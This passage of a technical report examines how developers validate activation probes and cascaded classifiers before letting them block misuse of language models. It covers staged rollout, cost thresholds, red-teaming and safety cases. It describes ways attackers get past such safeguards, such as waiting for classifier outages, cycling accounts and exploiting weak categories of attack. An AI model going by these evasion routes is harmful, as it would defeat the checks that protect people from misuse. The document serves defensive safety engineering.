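On stored jailbreaks, a cascade of this kind did better than the external classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computation. Nearly all the computation comes from the external classifier, so the cascade must have escalated about 1% of exchanges at that setting, a much smaller share than the live system escalates. Lowering the first threshold takes more computation, but the second stage can then catch attacks that the probe scores only moderately high.

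### Google DeepMind's version

Kramár and colleagues tested a two-threshold cascade, which performed best when it sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its weighted error was then lower than that of the selected probe (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). A cheaper setting still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

The combination can outperform either part because the two fail on different requests. Flash missed 13.51% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 26.25% for the probe, but it missed 8.74% of known jailbreaks, compared with the probe's 2.41%. Flash also flagged 14.09% of short hard negatives, about twice the probe's 6.71%. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to the language model raised the error again, presumably because the model was replacing confident probe decisions that were mostly right.

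The error bars are wide and most of them overlap, so the results are only weak evidence that a cascade is more accurate than a language model. They are good evidence that it can roughly match one at a small fraction of the cost. The team used stored prompts and tested only the users' inputs, so the results don't show whether a detector should interrupt an answer partway through.

In this design, a very high probe score is enough to flag an exchange without a check by the language model. A developer introducing blocking could leave out the upper threshold at first, so that every refusal also requires a flag from the language model. This would add few language model calls if few exchanges score that high, and the cases where the two classifiers disagree would show whether the probe is reliable enough to block alone. Google DeepMind does not describe this step, which is inferred from the design.

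### Human review

Human reviewers can check the exchanges that both stages flag before any of them leads to a refusal. They can also look at the account's whole history. A request for code that scans a network is weak evidence of misuse by itself, but stronger evidence if it follows twenty questions about one hospital's computers.

The system can also count flags per account and act only on repeated ones, which protects users who are flagged once by chance. OpenAI's developer documentation describes safeguard actions that depend on whether suspicious cybersecurity activity in an organisation's traffic exceeds a defined threshold. Suppose a harmless user sends 1,000 exchanges a month, each with a 0.05% chance of a wrong flag. If the flags are independent, the user has a 39% chance of at least one flag in the month but only a 1.4% chance of three or more. Counting flags does not protect users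 whose ordinary work looks like misuse. The biologist in the previous section's example, who sends 40 requests a day with a flag rate of 1.5%, would collect about 12 flags in 20 working days.

This kind of review depends on stored conversations. The rule in OpenAI's documentation applies to organisations without zero data retention. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, users of Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

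Review is also slow. It can lead to a ban, but only after the user has the answer. That may be soon enough for misuse that unfolds over weeks, such as a long hacking campaign. If a single answer could do serious harm, a ban comes too late, so the developer has a reason to block before it has reviewed many cases.

Asking the user to confirm a flagged action, instead of blocking it, would not work for a misuse detector because a malicious user would approve the action. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a confirmation step for GPT-6 Astra, but only for a monitor that detects unauthorised actions by the model itself. When that monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, it may prompt the user to review the action.

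### Blocking for some users first

The developer can test how people react to refusals by turning on blocking for a random 1% of accounts and keeping another 1% in shadow mode for comparison. The same probe scores both groups, so if flagged users behave differently afterwards, the refusals caused the difference, not the season or a new product feature.

The developer should assign accounts, not single requests, or attackers could simply resend a refused request.

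On a service with 10 million exchanges a day and a flag rate of 0.05%, a group of 1% would see about 50 refusals a day. Suppose the developer wants to know whether refusals drive people away. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of flagged users who return within a week in the two groups, then for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

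flagged users. To detect a fall from 80% to 75%, that is about 1,090 users in each group, or 22 days if every flag comes from a different person. Serious faults, such as a product where refusals appear as a blank screen, will show up much sooner.

After a refusal, a harmless user may explain the purpose and ask again, while an attacker may disguise the request. Either retry may score below the threshold, so retries are worth reading closely. An account whose scores on the same topic fall with each attempt until one is answered is a good candidate for human review.

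A partial rollout provides little evidence about protection, though. With 99% of accounts exempt from blocking, an attacker can keep opening accounts until one is exempt. Starting with one product has the same weakness, and that product's users may do different work from other users. When misuse could be very harmful, the developer can restrict access to the model instead of limiting which users are subject to blocking. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this.

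### How Anthropic's cybersecurity probes came to block requests

Anthropic's cybersecurity probes moved from detection to blocking within a few months. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues introduced them at the launch of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to track misuse and help Anthropic's safeguards team respond. They wrote that the company "may institute" real-time blocking, and warned that it would create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) also described blocking only as a possibility.

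Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, came next. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity chapter of its system card, Anthropic gave access only to vetted partners and used probes to monitor three categories of use. Anthropic did not block flagged requests, because these partners needed the model for defensive security work.

In April, Anthropic turned on blocking for Claude Opus 4.7, a model less capable than Mythos. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that the company wanted to learn from the safeguards in real use before releasing models like Mythos more widely. A weaker model is a sensible place to start because a missed attack does less damage, although attackers may also put less effort into defeating its safeguards.

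Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, states which flags lead to a refusal:

| Category | Example | Blocked by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | developing computer worms | yes |
| High-risk dual use | developing software exploits | yes |
| Dual use | finding vulnerabilities in software | no |

The card describes these safeguards as probe-based classifiers. Security professionals can apply for an exemption, and their applications give Anthropic another way to see whom the refusals affect. This misses anyone who doesn't know about the program or isn't willing to apply.

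Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes broader blocking for a more capable model. The safeguards are a cascade like the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they also block dual-use activities. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, so a user whose request is wrongly flagged usually still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality.

In September, Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5.1 system card that the new model's safeguards were designed to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5's but would allow some vulnerability discovery. The company had widened its block when it released a stronger model, then relaxed part of it three months later. The documented stages differ by category of request and by model, not by share of users.

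A developer may have to change a safeguard soon after launch. Fable 5 also had classifiers meant to prevent its use in developing competing frontier models. Two days after the launch, Anthropic changed them so that flagged requests fall back to an Opus model, as requests flagged by the other new safeguards do. The card does not identify these classifiers as probes.

### What is known about wrongful blocking and other developers

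A model's published refusal rates don't measure wrongful blocking by its probes. Opus 4.8 refused 0.36% of harmless but sensitive test requests through the API and 0.49% on claude.ai, but Anthropic measured these rates before adding safeguards such as real-time probes. To find out how often users are refused in total, a developer has to rerun the test with the detector switched on.

Complaints about Fable 5's biology safeguards don't fill this gap, because those classifiers are not known to be probes.

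OpenAI says it added "activation classifiers", which this report calls probes, to GPT-5.6's safeguards against cyber abuse. The safeguards for GPT-6 Astra build on that system. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It expected them to disrupt users more at launch than it ultimately wanted. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released version wouldn't create exploits and that OpenAI planned to give trusted users more access later. Because OpenAI combines activation classifiers with other classifiers and refusal training, an outsider can't tell which of them caused a particular refusal.

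Kramár and colleagues don't describe how Google introduced its probes for Gemini or say whether a flag leads to a refusal, so their paper can't serve as an example of staged blocking.

### Testing the whole system

Laboratory results apply to the live service only if it computes the same scores and acts on them correctly. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red-teaming that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks, and they warn that implementation or configuration errors can make even a perfect classifier useless.

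Their own probe shows how easily a difference could arise. They trained it on averages over 16 tokens, but the live system uses an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number:

eₜ = a·zₜ + (1 − a)·eₜ₋₁.

Here zₜ is the score at token t, and a sets how quickly old scores fade. A common choice to match a 16-token window is a = 2/17. With that value, if one stray token scores 40 and all the others score 0, the window average peaks at 2.5 and the moving average at 4.7. A threshold of 3 would then flag the exchange under the moving average but not under the window average. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by testing with the moving average as well.

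Kramár and colleagues' results suggest that the rule for combining tokens can have a large effect on error rates. When they evaluated the selected probe's design with a different rule, misses on automated red-team prompts fell from 42.46% to 22.97%, while false positives on short hard negatives rose from 6.71% to 12.75%. The threshold, and possibly the training run, also changed, so the rule may not account for the whole difference. Still, if a developer's live software combines tokens differently from its test software, the live error rates could differ from those measured in testing.

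An end-to-end test can follow these steps, which are again an engineering inference.

1. Store a few thousand exchanges with their laboratory scores, including long prompts, multi-turn conversations and several languages.
2. Replay them through every product and type of hardware. Use the stored answers, because a newly generated answer would have different activations.
3. Count how many exchanges cross the threshold in one place but not in the other. Small differences in the scores are normal, but a changed decision needs an explanation.
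4. Let some flagged requests run as a real user would send them. Check that the answer stops at the right point and that the fallback model receives the request.
5. Switch off the second classifier and see what happens to escalated exchanges.

If none of 3,000 replayed exchanges crosses the detector's threshold in either direction, the developer can be 95% sure that fewer than about 0.1% of similar exchanges would. That limit may be too loose for a detector that flags only 0.05% of traffic, so the test set should contain many exchanges with scores near the threshold.

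The fifth step requires the developer to decide how the system handles escalated exchanges when the second classifier is down. If the system lets them through, an attacker can wait for an outage or try to cause one by flooding the service with suspicious requests. Refusing them all would interrupt about 1 in 18 exchanges at Anthropic's escalation rate. OpenAI's documentation recommends refusal in a related case, when an outside developer's agent can take sensitive cybersecurity actions and the review of those actions is unavailable. As a middle course, the system could use the probe alone to decide which exchanges to block during an outage, at a threshold the developer has tested for this purpose.

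Capability tests can also be run with the safeguards on. Anthropic did this with CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model tries to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 78.8% of the tasks without safeguards and 1.0% with safeguards. On a test of finding and exploiting flaws without hints, the safeguards reduced the share of attempts that reached a certain level of control from 18.1% to 4.9%. Some of the remaining successes may be intended, since Anthropic doesn't block vulnerability detection by default on this model. The tasks in these tests are openly stated, so the tests check whether the safeguards work together but don't check whether they withstand jailbreaks.

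### Why a new model needs a new validation

A probe fits only one model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues ran their probe experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, but their production probe uses activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a new model's activation vectors have a different length, the old probe won't run, so the developer will notice immediately.

A smaller update is more treacherous. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, and quantisation stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. Neither normally changes the length of the activation vectors, so the old probe still runs and produces plausible scores. But if the update changes an activation vector from x to x + Δ, the score before the sigmoid changes by

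w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_dΔ_d.

Suppose the scores of harmless exchanges follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags the top 0.1%. If an update raises all the scores by half a standard deviation, the probe flags 0.48% of harmless exchanges, nearly five times as many. If it lowers them by the same amount, the false positive rate drops to 0.017%, which looks like an improvement on a dashboard, but the probe also misses more attacks. Real updates won't shift every score equally, and some may hardly matter. Scoring the same exchanges on both versions is the only way to measure an update's effect.

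Test results for one model can be a poor estimate for a neighbouring model, even with the same tier of safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 succeeded on about 107 of the CyberGym tasks (7.1%), while Opus 4.8 succeeded on 15 tasks, a difference that chance can't explain. Anthropic may have improved the probes between the releases, or the newer model may refuse more often by itself. The card does not separate these causes.

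Retraining the probe takes less time than revalidating it. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their training exchanges, and found it faster to recompute activations during training than to save and reload them. Recomputing also let them train several versions of a probe at once. After retraining, the developer has to set a new threshold, repeat the tests on held-out sources and designed test sets, and rerun the end-to-end test. The external classifier can probably stay the same because it reads text, but the new model may write differently, so the developer also has to check the combined score.

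A new model also changes which attacks reach the detector. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, 410 of 1,000 such requests would get past Sol's refusals and 85 would get past Astra's. The 85 are probably not typical of the 410, so a detector's miss rate on the 410 may be wrong for the 85. For Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier test periods and started a new wave of red-teaming.

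## What results justify the move from monitoring to blocking?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have put probes into service, but neither team's paper states an acceptance criterion, a result fixed in advance that a detector must reach before it moves to the next stage. The papers do show how well the detectors performed. Cunningham and colleagues report a calibration target, a flag rate and red-team counts, and Kramár and colleagues report nine error rates and a weighted average of them.

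### The rules that developers have published

xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, put a numerical rule in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 20. It would deploy a system on condition of "maintaining an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The queries come from an internal benchmark of harmless and restricted questions in biology and chemistry, which xAI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. xAI kept the rule in a version dated December 30, 2025.

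The rule covers the whole system, including the model's own refusals, so it isn't a criterion for any single detector. xAI also set no limit on how many of the benchmark's harmless questions the system may refuse, so a system that refused everything would pass. An answer rate just under 5% gives little protection against a persistent user. If each rephrasing had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, a user who tried 14 would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one answer.

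*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, points out that xAI didn't specify whether the rate it set as a limit applies with or without jailbreaks. The version on the LessWrong forum adds that xAI didn't say whether it had met the limit, and calls such thresholds "near-meaningless". That seems too harsh on numerical limits in general but fair for this one, because outsiders can use a published number only if they also know the test conditions and the result.

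The xAI (2026) framework that took effect on June 30, 2026 no longer includes the number. xAI still requires acceptable risk, with a safety margin, before it releases a model to the public, but the final decision now also reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. An outsider can't work out from this what miss rate would be too high.

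OpenAI has used a qualitative standard. In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, it committed not to deploy models with High capability, its term for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, until it had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the proposed directions for misuse safeguards fine but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

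### A cost rule for blocking

A developer can derive a criterion from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, H the harm that blocking averts if it is, and C the cost of refusing a harmless one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and letting the exchange through has an expected cost of pH. Blocking is therefore better when

pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + H).

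| H compared with C | Block when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 100 times | 0.99% |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% |

If H is 100 times C, the required precision is about 1%. The hypothetical probe in the first section is just below that, at 0.9%. In one day it would stop 90 harmful exchanges, which count as much as 9,000 wrongful refusals, but it would also wrongly refuse 10,000 requests. The probe in the hypothetical shadow run, with a precision of 20%, is well above the requirement.

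Here p is a measured frequency, not the probe's score, and it depends on the base rate π as well as on the score:

p / (1 − p) = [π / (1 − π)] × L,

where L is how many times more common that score is among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones. If 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful and H is 100C, a score justifies blocking only if it is about 1,000 times as common among harmful exchanges. Kramár and colleagues' weights make a miss about as bad as 10,000 wrong flags at this base rate, so their bar would be only 0.01%.

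The bar also depends on what happens to a flagged request. C is much smaller for an escalation than for a refusal, so a probe can miss the bar for blocking but still meet the bar for escalating. Answering flagged users with a weaker model instead of refusing also lowers C, but it may lower H too, since the weaker model might still help an attacker.

### Why p must be measured at the threshold

Average precision can tell a developer whether blocking every flag is better than blocking none. It can't show whether the threshold is in the right place, because confident flags at the top can make up for bad ones near the bottom. The 500 flags in the invented shadow run might divide like this:

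| Score | Flags | Harmful | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Middle | 150 | 18 | 12% |
| Just above the threshold | 250 | 2 | 0.8% |
| All flags | 500 | 100 | 20% |

With a precision bar of 1%, the developer should not block exchanges in the lowest band, even though overall precision is 20%. Raising the threshold above that band would prevent 248 wrongful refusals but let through two harmful exchanges, which together count as much as 200 wrongful refusals. The net gain is small, but the change would remove half of all flags.

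The probe with 0.9% precision could pass with a higher threshold, though it would catch fewer attacks. For example, if 80 of its 90 correct flags were among its 1,000 highest scores, flagging only those 1,000 would raise its precision to 8%.

To estimate p at the threshold, reviewers have to label exchanges from a narrow band around it, and the estimate will be rough. Two harmful exchanges in a sample of 250 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.9%. In the section on scoring live traffic, reviewers found 6 harmful exchanges among 950 just below the threshold, or 0.6%, with an interval from about 0.2% to 1.4%. Both intervals include 1%, so if the bar is 1%, neither sample shows whether the threshold is too high or too low. If H were 1,000C, however, the bar would be 0.1%, and the second sample would be a clear reason to lower the threshold because its whole interval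 is above that bar.

### Estimating the harm averted

H, the harm averted by blocking, is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. It is smaller than the damage an attack would do, because a blocked attacker may rephrase the request, use another company's model or look the answer up. Many people who send harmful requests are also just curious and would never have attacked anyone. Most of the harm averted probably comes from blocking a few exchanges, and nobody can identify them afterwards because the attacks didn't happen.

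Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, give a model for estimating the harm at stake. The authors come from Redwood Research, MATS, MIT and the UK's AI Security Institute. They consider novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The expected damage per year is

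R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds, and f(t) the distribution of lengths. The integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates R without the AI assistant, with an unguarded assistant and with a guarded one.

The model represents safeguards as a delay. Suppose a novice needs 300 useful requests and makes 10 a day, which takes 30 days with an unguarded assistant. If red-teaming suggests that getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success. Novices who give up before then make less progress than they would have without the safeguards.

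With 20 attempts a year and damage of $10 billion per success, both invented, the results might be:

| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.10% | $200 million |
| Unguarded assistant | 0.50% | $1 billion |
| Guarded assistant | 0.15% | $300 million |

The safeguards avert $700 million a year in this example. If they do so by blocking 70,000 harmful exchanges, the average H is $10,000. Clymer and colleagues don't calculate this average, but it connects their model to the cost rule. At that H, the bar is 1% if a wrongful refusal costs $100 and 0.01% if it costs $1.

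Most of the inputs come from expert judgement, and H would be ten times smaller with 2 attempts a year instead of 20. The average also includes the effects of every safeguard, not just the probe. A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by calculating how large H must be for blocking to be worthwhile. If the precision just above the threshold is 5%, blocking is worthwhile as long as H is more than 19 times C. People who disagree about whether H is 100C or 10,000C can still agree that it exceeds 19C.

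The rule has a strange consequence when H is enormous. If preventing one harmful answer were worth a billion refusals, the bar would be far below the base rate, and the developer should block every request in the domain without running a probe. Anthropic came close to this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Such a policy can be right for a while, but the developer should defend it as a decision about the domain, because it depends little on the detector's accuracy.

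### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can join the test results of a detector to a decision about the whole service. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the main claim is that the assistant doesn't raise a class of risk above a threshold T. Three claims support it:

- the assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular route to harm;
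- with the safeguards and the developer's procedures in place, the risk along that route stays below T;
- the safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

The claim about safeguards and procedures needs the most evidence. The developer has to show that the test requests represent what novices would ask, that the deployed safeguards are at least as strong as the tested ones, and that the red-teamers are more competent than the average novice. For a probe, an end-to-end test on the live service would help show that the deployed safeguard matches the tested one. Tests on held-out sources can help show that a good result extends to unfamiliar requests.

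Clymer and colleagues test some safeguards separately. Red-teamers don't lose their accounts during the main evaluation, because repeated bans would slow the work and make the results erratic. Instead, the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds to their recorded time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The same approach would suit a probe whose flags count towards a ban.

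The hypothetical developer deploys only if the estimated risk is below T, and keeps red-teaming afterward. If the forecast risk approaches T, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month. In a simulation with example figures, the risk exceeds T three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so responding within a month is soon enough. The authors acknowledge that this wouldn't work for attacks that take days.

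They also describe the harm estimate as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that very conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. The main claim also covers only misuse. Like xAI's rule, it doesn't account for wrongful refusals, so a service that answered nobody would satisfy it. A developer who uses a safety case to justify blocking also needs a claim that the burden on harmless users stays below a stated limit.

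### Hard limits or one weighted score

The cost rule leads to a single score, the expected cost of all mistakes. Each kind of exchange also needs its own hard limit on errors, because a good average can hide one terrible result, as it did when the attention probe missed 87.88% of attacks in very long prompts.

The published results for sixteen classifiers show how the two methods differ. Suppose a developer allows false positives on at most 1% of short ordinary requests and 15% of every other kind of harmless exchange, and misses on at most 50% of every kind of attack. These limits are invented, but the error rates come from Kramár and colleagues. Seven classifiers pass and nine fail, including the one with the lowest weighted error. Some of them are:

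| Classifier | Rank by weighted error | Result | Reason for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | fails | flags 19.67% of multi-turn hard negatives |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | passes | |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 3 | passes | |
| Selected probe | 6 | passes | |
| Selected design with twice as many sets of attention weights | 7 | fails | misses 50.58% of automated red-team prompts |
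| Attention probe | 9 | fails | misses 87.88% of long attacks |
| MultiMax, trained and run with the same rule | 12 | passes | |

Gemini 2.5 Flash apparently flagged 12 of 61 harmless conversations, when 9 would have been within the limit. The seventh-ranked design missed about 218 of 431 prompts and would have passed with 215. In both cases, a difference of three test exchanges changes the result. Kramár and colleagues saw this kind of jump when they tried hard cutoffs for false positives, and dropped the cutoffs because they were too confusing.

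That is a good reason to keep cutoffs out of a score used to develop a probe. An engineer who lowers the false positive rate from 1.3% to 1.1% needs to see that progress, and a 1% cutoff would hide it. The objection is weaker for the decision to block, because that decision is yes or no. A developer can use a weighted score to improve the probe and set its threshold, then apply hard limits to the finished version.

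Confidence intervals make the decision less arbitrary. A probe passes if its whole interval lies within the limit and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the limit falls inside the interval, the developer collects more examples. By this standard, the attention probe clearly fails on long attacks, but the two narrow failures are unresolved. The selected probe's pass is also unresolved, because the interval for its false positive rate on multi-turn hard negatives reaches 22%.

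Another reason to limit misses for each kind of attack is that attackers will concentrate on whichever kind the detector misses, while an average weights each kind by a share the developer chose. Ordinary users don't seek out a detector's mistakes, so an average weighted by real traffic fairly measures the total burden on them. Groups that bear most of the refusals still need their own limits.

The limits a probe must meet before it blocks requests have to be few and based on adequate samples. A good probe with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests has only a 66% chance of passing all four. With twenty such tests, the chance falls to about 12%.

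### Comparison with the safeguards already in place

A new probe usually joins a system that already refuses some requests, so it should be judged only on the refusals it adds. Suppose a probe flags 500 exchanges in a hypothetical test and 100 of them are harmful, a precision of 20%. If the existing safeguards already stop 90 of the harmful exchanges and 50 of the harmless ones, turning on the probe adds 10 correct refusals and 350 wrong ones. The precision of these additional refusals is 2.8%, which is still above a threshold of 1%. If the existing safeguards had stopped 98 of the harmful exchanges, the precision would be 0.6%, and the probe would do more harm than good.

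A new system can be worth adopting even if it is worse than the old one on some measures. Anthropic's cascade with a probe refused 14 more exchanges per 100,000 than the cascade without one. Its clear gain was that it used less computation. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it offers the best balance of robustness, computation and refusals, which is reasonable but depends on how much weight the saving in computation gets.

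Medical researchers handle this problem with non-inferiority trials. They state in advance how much worse a cheaper or more convenient treatment may be, then test whether it stays within that margin. For example, a developer could allow up to 20 additional refusals per 100,000 exchanges in return for a large saving, and set a similar margin for misses. Both systems should score the same traffic, which Anthropic's two systems did not do.

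### Fixing the criteria before seeing the results

The AI Security Institute's five-step process for evaluating safeguards starts by stating the requirements they should satisfy. A developer that waits for the results before setting requirements can nearly always find a reasonable-sounding one that the probe meets. In Anthropic's 2025 red-team round, the count of serious breaches was either nine or zero depending on the level of detail required, and either level would have been defensible beforehand.

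A useful criterion specifies the version of the probe and its threshold, the test set, the number of examples, the limit, the confidence level and the consequence of failing. For example, it could read, "With 97.5% confidence, version 3 flags at most 5% of harmless security requests, measured on 600 previously unused requests; otherwise it doesn't block." "Few false positives on security questions" isn't enough. The developer can store the criterion with a date where the team can't quietly edit it. Changing it later may be sensible, but the record should then show the old criterion, the new one and the reason for the change.

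Repeating a test until the probe passes defeats the purpose. Suppose a probe is just bad enough that it should fail, and each test has a 5% chance of passing it by luck. After ten independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

An inadequate probe can pass by chance if it is tested repeatedly, and small changes between tests don't prevent this unless they improve the probe. One solution is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a false pass among the attempts, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and half the previous share for each further attempt. The total chance then never exceeds 5%, however many times the developer tries.

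The stricter tests need modestly more examples. To show that an error rate is below 1% when the test finds no errors, the developer needs 299 examples at the ordinary 5% significance level, 368 at 2.5% and 437 at 1.25%. Each attempt also needs new examples, and collecting them usually takes more work than enlarging the sample. The developer can reuse examples if the test failed because of a fault in the test itself, such as mislabelled requests. The developer can then correct the labels and score the set again, provided that reviewers also check the exchanges the probe appeared to get right, because correcting only its apparent mistakes could raise its score but never lower it.

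### Who should decide

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether safeguards sufficiently reduce severe risks. The group can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protection. Recommending further evaluation is useful when results neither clearly pass nor clearly fail. The company's leadership makes the final decision, so the group can't stop a deployment that the leadership wants.

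Different people could estimate the terms in the cost rule, though no developer in these sources describes dividing the work this way. Estimating p is a measurement problem, so people who didn't build the probe can run the tests and report the results. Experts on weapons or cyberattacks can help estimate H. For C, the developer should ask the people it might refuse, such as security engineers and biologists, because a refusal that seems minor to the developer may stop a day's work. Someone responsible for both these people's losses and a small chance of disaster should decide how to weigh them, since that isn't a technical question.

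A product team suffers when users complain, and a safeguards team suffers when an attack gets through, so neither should set the limits alone. Clymer and colleagues also consider incentives for their red team, which earns large sums for getting past the safeguards and holds no company shares that might give its members a reason to fail.

### One probe through every stage

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to use a probe to block cyberattack requests on a coding product. The developer assumes that H is 100C, so the bar for blocking is about 1%. Before testing, the developer writes down four criteria. The shadow run counts only flags on exchanges that the existing safeguards let through.

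| Stage | Criterion (illustrative) | First version (illustrative) | Second version (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst held-out source | catches at least 50% of attacks | 62%, pass | 55%, pass |
| Hard negatives, 600 requests | upper limit on the false positive rate is at most 5% | 42 flagged, upper limit 9%, **fail** | 15 flagged, upper limit 4%, pass |
| Red-team round, 500 hours | no attack works on 5 or more of 8 target requests | not run | best attack works on 3, pass |
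| Shadow run, 1 million exchanges | lower limit on precision among the 100 lowest-scoring flags is above 1% | not run | 6 harmful, lower limit 2.6%, pass |
| Decision | all four criteria met | log and escalate only | begin blocking for 1% of accounts |

The first version of the detector flags 7% of the hard negatives, with an upper confidence limit of 9%, above the permitted 5%. The product team proposes raising the permitted rate to 10%, since ordinary users would hardly notice. The developer refuses because only the result has changed since it chose 5%. Raising the detector's threshold instead would lower the share of attacks caught on the worst held-out source from 62% to 41%, below the required 50%.

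The developer reads the 42 flagged requests and finds that 31 come from people checking their own company's code for weaknesses. It adds 2,000 similar harmless requests to the training data. It also adds the 600 test requests, which can no longer serve as a fair test, and collects 600 new ones for testing. In the meantime, the first version of the detector can still send suspicious exchanges to a second classifier.

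After retraining, the developer sets a new threshold and repeats the test on held-out sources. The share of attacks caught on the worst source falls to 55%, presumably because some attacks resemble the new harmless examples, but this is still enough. The probe also passes the second test on hard negatives, which uses a stricter confidence level (98.75% instead of 97.5%) to allow for the extra attempt.

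In 500 hours, the red-teamers find no attack that works on five targets. If such discoveries occur at random, this result is still compatible with a rate of one every 167 hours, so the developer keeps the red-team program running after launch. In the shadow run, reviewers find 72 of the probe's 400 flagged exchanges harmful, an overall precision of 18%. But the criterion applies to the 100 flags nearest the threshold, where precision is 6%, with a lower 95% confidence limit of 2.6%.

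At that lower limit, blocking is worthwhile if H is at least 37 times C. The developer's assumption of 100 could be more than double the true ratio without changing the decision. If the company's leadership decided that stopping a harmful exchange was worth only 10 wrongful refusals, the bar would rise to 9%. With the same results, the developer would then need to set a higher threshold and run another round of tests on misses before it began blocking.
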